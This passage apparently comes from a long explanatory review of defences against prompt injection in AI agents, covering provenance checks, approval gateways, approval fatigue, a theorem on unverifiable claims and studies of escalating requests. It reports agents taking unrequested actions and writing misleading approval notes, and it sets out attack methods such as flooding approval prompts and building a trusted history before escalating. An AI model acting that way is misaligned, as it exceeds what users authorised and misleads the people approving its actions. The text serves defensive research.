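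Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES with 195 attacks in six settings, including food delivery, travel booking and GitHub. An attacker model had up to ten attempts at each case. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and the defence's reasoning and verdict. It wrote new attacks for each defence. The table gives averages over the six settings. "Useful work" is the average score on ordinary tasks without an attack.

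| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 31B | Useful work, Gemma 4 31B | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna | Useful work, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| A model reviews each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes planted commands | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
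| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

The rates for PIPES correspond to four successful attacks against Gemma and three against Luna. The slight increase in useful work is probably due to chance. In the worst setting, useful work fell by five percentage points, which is one task in 20.

These are strong results against an attacker who could study the defence, but Gemma 4 31B played both the attacker and the assessor, and a more capable attacker might do better. In three of the six settings, the researchers also left out any case in which an ordinary value for the field could have caused the harmful action, so those tests don't cover lies that a source tells about matters within its own authority.

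PIPES may also be vulnerable to false numbers. It checks that a number has the right format and then trusts it when assessing other fields, but a false price can have the right format. In those same three settings, the attacker could alter text but not numbers.

PIPES also adds a language model call for each response it assesses. Kariyappa and colleagues do not report how much time or money this takes. Someone has to write the priors for each tool. The researchers hope that tool developers will publish them, but for the tests they had to derive the priors from documentation and sample data.

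The priors seem to account for most of PIPES's detections. When PIPES flagged an attack on a field with a fixed prior, the reason was almost always that the content did not belong there. In emails and other open-ended content, attacks usually broke both rules. PIPES rarely flagged anything only for contradicting a more trusted source.

### What provenance can and cannot establish

Provenance can establish who could have written a claim, but that group may be much larger than the group who did. Suppose the department head records her approvals in a spreadsheet that every employee can edit. Her genuine approvals would then list every employee as a possible author, including the requester, so a policy that excludes requesters would reject them. To fix this, the company would have to restrict who can edit the spreadsheet.

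A label can also be wrong about who wrote something. If a thief sends an approval from the department head's email account, the mail service will verify the address and the program will label the message as hers. Kariyappa and colleagues leave this kind of attack to future work.

Even a correct source label does not show that a claim is true. If the department head approves the wrong payment request, the agent will pay it. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES can let a false claim through if it comes from the expected source, is the kind of thing that source should provide, and contradicts nothing more trusted. A restaurant is the expected source for descriptions of its own food, so if it describes a spicy dish as mild, a user who asked for mild noodles will get spicy ones.

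## Approval by a person

When a program can't decide whether to allow an action, it usually asks the user, as the gate does when a certificate is missing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a run. Asking makes sense because the user often knows things the agent can't find out. Michelle, for example, knew that she had never written the reply quoted in the attacker's email. In the refund example, the user is less able to answer, because they would have to check with the department head or in the finance system to find out whether she approved a request.

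The agent also has to ask the right person. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from an earlier study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both times, the person who had requested the reset answered in the same conversation, and that person was not the agent's owner.

### What the products' prompts showed

Choi and colleagues published screenshots of confirmation prompts from agents they had deceived with forged records. Claude in Chrome's prompt showed the website's name and a request to click there, but not which element Claude would click or why. A user who had asked for a summary of reviews would have seen the same prompt whether the click loaded more text or bought the product.

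Claude Code's approval prompt for the package installation was more informative but also more misleading. It showed the exact command, with a note that the maintainer had suggested the package. The agent wrote that note based on the forged comment in its context, so the user received the attacker's claim from their own assistant.

For the pull request, the approval prompt showed the merge command and the request's number, but nothing about the code. The agent's reasoning on screen made the merge look safe because it relied on the forged check. A developer could have found the malicious change by reading the code outside the agent, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

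Commands can also be hard to judge when nobody has forged anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. It gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a script. Approving the command permits whatever the script contains.

### Tying an approval to one action

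Kodathala and colleagues propose that a compromised agent must not be able to produce an approval, and that each approval must cover exactly the action that runs. *Effect binding* ties an approval to one exact action. With *trusted rendering*, a component other than the agent writes what the user sees.

Their system, ASU, does both. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot control. Every consequential tool call must pass through this gateway.

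1. *Description.* The agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which converts it to a standard form, the *effect descriptor* $\Delta$. This lists the tool, every argument, all the recipients or accounts, and an expiry time. The agent's explanation is not part of it. The gateway then computes $h = H(\Delta)$, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in $\Delta$ changes.
2. *Policy.* Fixed rules allow the call, deny it or require approval. If they require approval, the gateway stores $\Delta$ and gives the agent only a reference number.
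3. *Card.* The user's phone shows a card that ordinary code has generated from $\Delta$. The title lists every recipient, and the card makes hidden characters visible. The agent's explanation sits in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
4. *Signature.* If the user approves, the phone signs a second fingerprint with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the phone. Leaving out a fixed label, this is

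$$c = H(h,\ id,\ n,\ g)$$

where $id$ identifies the approval, $n$ is a value used only once, and $g$ identifies any permission the user has added for similar actions.

5. *Execution.* The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used, and runs the stored $\Delta$. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

An approval for one payment therefore cannot pay someone else, and it cannot pay the same person twice.

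Many agents lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages that developers use to build or connect agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could test effect binding, four allowed someone to change the action after the user had approved it. In five, rolling back the run's saved state let one approval execute an action twice. Some services instead represent an approval as a token that other services accept as proof. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) reports that such a token can be misused if it is not tied to a particular user, resource and purpose.

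### How well the design worked

No people took part in the tests of ASU, and most of the approvers were simple programs with assumed error rates. In the scripted scenarios, a fully compromised agent tried four attacks that take effect after an approval. It replaced the arguments, reused an approval to make an $80 payment twice, extended a permission for status emails to a new recipient, and redirected a file link. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never succeeded against ASU.

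Trusted rendering matters when the agent's description is wrong. Kodathala and colleagues tested 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. They had the agent request the attacker's action but describe the user's. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Agent writes the card | Gateway's card, with the agent's explanation | Gateway's card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
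| Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The approver in the first row never overlooks a difference, so a person would do worse. The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. The second row suggests leaving out the agent's explanation, since the accurate text beside it doesn't help an approver who believes the explanation.

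The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused when they saw the gateway's card. Across 23 attacks, showing the card raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%.

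The models also refused 16% of harmless actions on the gateway's card, compared with none on the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, which used placeholders for the text of messages. The stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals was the placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

The other overhead was modest. The gateway's own processing took a few milliseconds per approval, and ordinary AgentDojo tasks needed an average of 0.75 prompts. But developers have to declare each tool's arguments in advance. Showing the card on a phone instead of the agent's machine made no measurable difference, but none of the tests compromised that machine's display.

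### Floods of requests

An attacker who can't disguise an action can ask for approval again and again. If an approver misses a bad request with probability $m$, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one approval in $k$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - m)^k$$

With a miss rate of 5%, this is 14% for three requests and 79% for 30.

ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations with up to 30 attack requests in a session, these limits reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven approval mechanisms, and none of them had any limit within a run.

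*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated reviewer backed by data tracking. Even when the reviewer never tired, the rate of severe actions reached 92.6% under repeated requests. The paper proposes refusing automatically after a fixed number of requests, which caps $k$. In the refund example, an attacker could cause a flood of requests without compromising the agent, just by sending many emails, and the limit might then block Ana's request too.

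### How often people approve mistaken actions

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

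An automated reviewer called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it allowed. Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results do not show how often a person or auto mode would catch a normal-looking payment made for a false reason. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

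In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't measure how often people approve something they should have rejected. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts that accurately described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another, Claude Sonnet 5 had allowed some actions in advance and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The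 remaining group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The table shows how often participants approved unrequested actions when prompted.

| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | User set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
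| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a traveller might welcome the call to the airport. Without that action, the first group's rate falls to 32.4%. The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because participants saw a prompt only if their own rule was to ask, which they chose in 114 of 140 cases. Nobody had real money or data at stake, and the study included no attacker. Still, people given an accurate description of an action they had not requested often approved it.

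Smaller studies suggest that showing people more information does not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected a coding agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Time pressure matters too. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

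### An accurate prompt and a false reason

Effect binding and trusted rendering accurately show the user what will happen, but not whether the reason for it is true. In the tests of ASU, an approver could catch most attacks by comparing the card with the user's request. In the refund example, an approver who did this would find nothing wrong, because the user asked the agent to pay approved requests and the card accurately shows the payee, account and sum. The department head's decision is not an argument of the payment tool, so it does not appear in $\Delta$. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action that the card displays truthfully.

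The same distinction applies to the forged records. A card based on the browser program's own table of identifiers would have named the purchase button, and a user who wanted a summary could have seen the mistake. For the package, an accurate card would show the same installation command and could leave out the false statement about the maintainer, but the user would need to see the real list of comments to learn that no maintainer had recommended the package. For the pull request, the user would need to see the real code.

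A useful prompt would therefore show the evidence for the precondition alongside the action. For the refund requests, it might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Attacker's request | Ana's request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The exact payee, account and sum | The exact payee, account and sum |
| Condition set by the user | The department head has approved this request | The department head has approved this request |
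| Independent evidence | No approval in the finance system, with the time of the check | An approval in the finance system, with its date and record number |
| Unconfirmed claim | The requester's email states that she approved it | The requester's email states that she approved it |

A program outside the agent would have to supply the evidence, as with the gate's certificates. The prompt should also distinguish finding no approval from being unable to check.

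If the finance system is offline, the evidence line is the same for Ana and the attacker, so the user has to ask the department head. The user should contact her at an address or number they already have, because any contact details in the email could have come from the attacker. People refuse fewer dangerous commands as they see more prompts, so it makes sense to save the prompts for cases like this, which a program cannot settle.

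## The limit set by claims that cannot be checked

Sometimes the user can't find out whether a claim is true either. Suppose the finance system is offline, the department head is on a long flight, and a refund request arrives with a claim that she approved it. The latest version of the paper by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian includes a short proof that no policy for such requests can pay every genuine one and withhold payment on every false one.

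### The theorem

Let $w$ be a state of the world, and let $V$ be the agent's means of checking claims, including how much time and money it can spend on them. Once the agent has checked what it can, it observes

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w),\; u_V(w))$$

where $z_V(w)$ is the verified evidence and $u_V(w)$ is everything else, such as the unconfirmed statements in an email. The observation covers all that the agent has when it decides, including its history, memory and tool results.

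The theorem compares two states that produce the same observation. In $w^+$, the department head approved the request, so paying is right. In $w^-$, the requester made up the approval. He needed only to write an email, and no verified evidence contradicts him. The email has the same sender, sum, account number and wording in both states. This comparison is stricter than the earlier one between Ana and the attacker, whose emails carry different names.

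A policy $\pi$ sets the probability that the agent takes an action $a$ after a given observation. The proof takes four steps.

1. The two states produce the same observation. Call it $o$.
2. The policy has only $o$ to go on, so the agent pays with the same probability, $q = \pi(o, a)$, in both states.
3. In $w^-$, the attack therefore succeeds with probability $q$. In $w^+$, the agent withholds a legitimate payment with probability $1 - q$.
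4. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

An agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way will be wrong in one of the two states. A more capable model, or a human clerk with the same information, would face the same problem, because the proof assumes nothing about how the policy turns an observation into a decision.

A corollary extends the result to agents that can choose how to check claims. If every available choice of $V$ leaves some action with a pair of states like this, the agent faces the trade-off whichever $V$ it chooses. A check that takes more time or resources than the agent has doesn't count as available.

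### What the mistakes cost

The two probabilities add up to 1, but the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a company receives 1,000 approvals it cannot check, 20 of them forged. Paying on a forged approval costs $5,000, and withholding payment on a genuine one costs $100 in delay and complaints.

| Policy | Forged approvals paid | Genuine approvals withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
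| Always pay | 20 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 980 | $98,000 |
| Toss a coin | 10 on average | 490 on average | $99,000 on average |

Acting at random can't beat the better of the two fixed policies, since its expected cost always lies between theirs. Which one is better depends on the share of forgeries. With $L$ for the loss from one wrong payment and $C$ for the cost of withholding one genuine payment, the two policies cost the same when the forged share is

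$$p^* = \frac{C}{L + C} = \frac{100}{5000 + 100} \approx 1.96\%$$

Paying is cheaper than refusing only when the share of false requests is below this threshold. For a routine acknowledgement, an unwanted reply might do only as much harm as a missing one. The threshold would then be 50%, and the agent should reply unless most such requests are false.

The share of approvals that are forged also depends on the agent's policy, because attackers who learn that it pays every unconfirmed request will send more forgeries. If 40 of the 1,000 approvals were forged, always paying would cost $200,000 and always refusing would cost $96,000.

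Now suppose the company adds a check that correctly settles 90% of the forged claims and 90% of the genuine ones. Two forgeries and 98 genuine approvals remain unsettled. Paying them all costs $10,000 and refusing them all costs $9,800, each a tenth of the loss without the check. If the company refuses the unsettled approvals, it saves $88,200 compared with refusing every approval, so the check is worth buying for up to about $88 per approval.

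However, an attacker would try to make claims that the check cannot settle. If all 20 forgeries are among the unsettled approvals, along with the 98 genuine ones, paying them all still costs $100,000, while refusing them all costs only $9,800. Against such an attacker, the check is useful only if the agent refuses the approvals that remain unsettled.

### When indistinguishable cases exist

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the theorem does not show that every deployment has pairs of indistinguishable states. They explain that this depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm decides whether the action is right. If the finance system comes back online and requesters can't write to it, the verified evidence differs between the two states, so the agent can tell them apart. The theorem also does not show that defence is useless, since every check that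 separates such a pair removes one case where the agent must choose between two mistakes.

They argue informally that the problem will persist because an attacker can invent an endless variety of contexts, while each means of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an agent that will act for any sufficiently good reason, but less so when the user has fixed the condition in advance. If the agent is told to pay only requests that the finance system lists as approved, a story about an approval by phone makes no difference, even if it is true. An employee whose department head did approve his request by phone has to wait until she records the approval. The theorem takes the norm as given, but a company can often choose one that it can check.

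An agent can't check some conditions because no record of them exists. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. The agent may be able to look up when the client wrote, but it can't look up whether the client will leave.

The user's intentions are also hard to verify. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) contrasts them with rules such as a spending limit. A program can predict whether a tool call will exceed the limit and later confirm whether it did, but it can only estimate whether the user wanted the call, because it can't observe the user's mind. The paper recommends presenting that estimate to the user as an estimate, with a level of confidence. Asking the user about a particular action usually gives much better evidence than guessing, but an agent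 that asked about every action would be little help.

### The title and the proof

The title *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* fits the paper's informal argument better than its theorem. The theorem is about a choice between two errors, accepting false requests and refusing honest ones, and the title mentions only the first. An agent that refuses every request it can't verify will never fall for a false one of this kind, but it will refuse honest people whose requests it can't verify. The abstract also claims more than the theorem proves. It says an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked action appears legitimate, while the theorem assumes such a context and derives the consequences. However, the word "may" qualifies the title's claim, and the appendix states the theorem's scope clearly.

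No detailed critique of the proof seems to have been published. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a guide for practitioners, describes the impossibility argument as being about separating data from instructions. That fairly describes the paper's overall criticism, but the theorem doesn't use the distinction. It would apply equally to an agent that could separate the two perfectly, since a false approval is data.

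*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, for defences that rewrite an input before the model reads it. If such a defence leaves every safe input unchanged and turns every unsafe input into a safe one, it must discard information. When it turns an unsafe input $u$ into a safe input $s$, the model can't distinguish the two, because it also receives $s$ when the original input is $s$. The proof assumes that each input is either safe or unsafe, but in the refund case the same email is safe to act on in one state and unsafe in the other. No rewriting rule based only on the email can handle it correctly in both states.

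Proofs can also establish what a defence achieves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix a plan before reading any untrusted content. Under one simple rule, when the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that this rule stops injections from leaking anything the plan itself could not reveal. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one call.

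This result is compatible with the trade-off, because the rule sets the probability of using a withdrawn tool to zero. An agent that has to answer an email after reading it could no longer do so. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call also counts as secure by his definition, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. He also leaves out attacks in which the agent acts without leaking anything, such as when it pays a false refund.

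### Earlier requests as evidence of what the user delegated

Agents can often learn more about what their users have authorised, even when they can't verify what an outsider claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of a history of legitimate requests, using 300 scenarios in email, coding, project management and finance. In each scenario, the user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague. The colleague makes one, three, five or ten such requests, which the agent carries out, and then asks for something the user did not delegate.

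In one scenario, a campaign manager named Noah lets the agent create and update tasks for his colleague Lena. After five such requests, she asks it to mark a task as high priority. In another, a colleague who is allowed to request financial reports asks the agent to approve an expense. The table shows how often the models carried out the final request with and without the history.

| Model | Without history | With history |
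|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models carried out permitted requests at about the same rate with a history (93.0% to 94.0%) as without one (91.6% to 95.0%), so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

The instructions for generating the scenarios were based on the opposite expectation, that a run of permitted requests would lead agents to extend their authority. Instead, the models seem to have learned from the earlier requests what sort of thing the user had in mind. Claude benefited far more than the other two models, which still carried out about a quarter of the requests they should have referred to the user.

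The strict scoring counted any tool call in response to the final request as a mistake, and 82 of the scenarios involved requests close in kind and risk to the permitted ones, like Lena's. The instructions for generating the scenarios describe this boundary as the most ambiguous. Also, the history may not have been the only source of information about the user's limits. In the published expense scenario, the user says at the start to check before any approvals, which already rules out the final request.

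### Explicit limits

A clear statement from the user helped more than a history did, though the two experiments used different tasks. In the earlier test of mixed requests, when the user stated a limit on outside communication, unauthorised messages fell from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

The scenarios covered 50 professional fields. In one scenario, a company's chief lawyer lets the agent log status updates for the paralegals. A paralegal forwards an email and asks the agent to update a patent case and to tell an outside lawyer that the company accepts a liability clause. An agent that does both may commit the company to a contract term its chief lawyer never approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the agent applies the permission for one request to the other because the two arrive together.

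The added limit probably works so well because checking whether an address belongs to someone outside the company is easier for the agent than guessing whether the chief lawyer would mind the message. Ordinary code can also check addresses, so a gate that held back external messages could have stopped the ones that GPT-5.2 still sent.

Other studies found large effects from stating limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which removing the statement of what Claude Code was authorised to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent with a vague prompt contacted up to 220 people, although only 14 were eligible.

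But users rarely spell out their limits, and a limit can be too broad. If the chief lawyer requires approval for all outside messages, the agent can't confirm a meeting time without asking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that tests that only count violations would not measure this drawback.

### How an attacker could exploit a history

An agent that learns its limits from past interactions could also learn the wrong limits from them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who shapes the early interactions could lead the agent to misjudge what the user has delegated to it, but they did not test this. In their scenarios, the earlier requests all stayed within the user's limits, and the colleague never referred to those requests when asking for something more.

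In the refund example, a dishonest employee could proceed as follows.

1. He submits several small claims that the department head has really approved. The agent pays them, as it should.
2. He submits another small claim and says the approval is on its way. The agent has always found his claims to be in order, and pays.
3. He submits a large claim with the same explanation and points out that the agent accepted it last time.

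During the first stage, the attacker's record is identical to an honest employee's. In the theorem, the history is part of the observation, so a good record does not distinguish the two states if a patient attacker can build the same one. By the last stage, the history also contains a payment that looks like a precedent, although the user never agreed to it.

Several studies describe parts of this pattern. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports attackers who first asked for a registration fee of 50 yuan and then for more than 3,000 yuan. The agents judged each request separately, without considering the growing total. *TACT-Bench* (2026) turns the approach into a standard test called "foot-in-the-door", in which a simulated user works up to a prohibited request through a series of smaller ones, six by default.

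*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) isolated the effect of appealing to an earlier agreement. Every agent in the test had accepted limited cooperation with another agent. The appeal raised the number that made an unauthorised request from 26 of 60 to 58 of 60, even though the agreement, the proposed action and the permissions were the same. In another condition, only four of 60 made such a request, but none completed their assigned work, so the low rate was not a sign of good judgement.

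Agents can spot a pattern in a user's requests by comparing notes. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one agent warned another that the same user had asked both of them research questions and then made requests about their files. The second agent, which had complied with every request, replied that it had grown comfortable with "just this small thing" and had not noticed where the requests were heading. The agents' interpretation does not establish what the user intended.

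An attacker may not need to have taken part in the earlier conversation. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can read a user's conversation with an agent but cannot change it. The attacker later plants a single message that cites something true from the conversation as a reason for an unauthorised action. For instance, if a transfer failed, the attacker can present their own transfer as the way to complete it. The agent can confirm that the earlier transfer failed, but this does not show that the user wants the new one.

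Against Qwen3.5-27B on AgentDojo, these messages succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own injections. But ChatInject, the attack that forges message markers, reached 32.3%, so reading the conversation gave little advantage over a strong existing attack. Citing the conversation to create time pressure raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over a reference attack without access to the conversation, while two other uses of it changed the rate by less than two points.

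One precaution is to keep what the user authorised separate from what the agent has done. The agent would then report a past payment made without approval as a mistake instead of treating it as a precedent. It should also treat the user's past approvals with some caution, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that repeated approvals can reflect habit or fatigue instead of a deliberate choice. Authority can also spread without an attacker. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of the 695 failures it collected as cases where authority given for one purpose gradually spread to others.

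A limit on the running total would address the series of growing payments, but not corrupted verification. In some attacks in the same study, the agent contacted the user's family to verify the story, but an accomplice confirmed it and the agent went ahead with more confidence.
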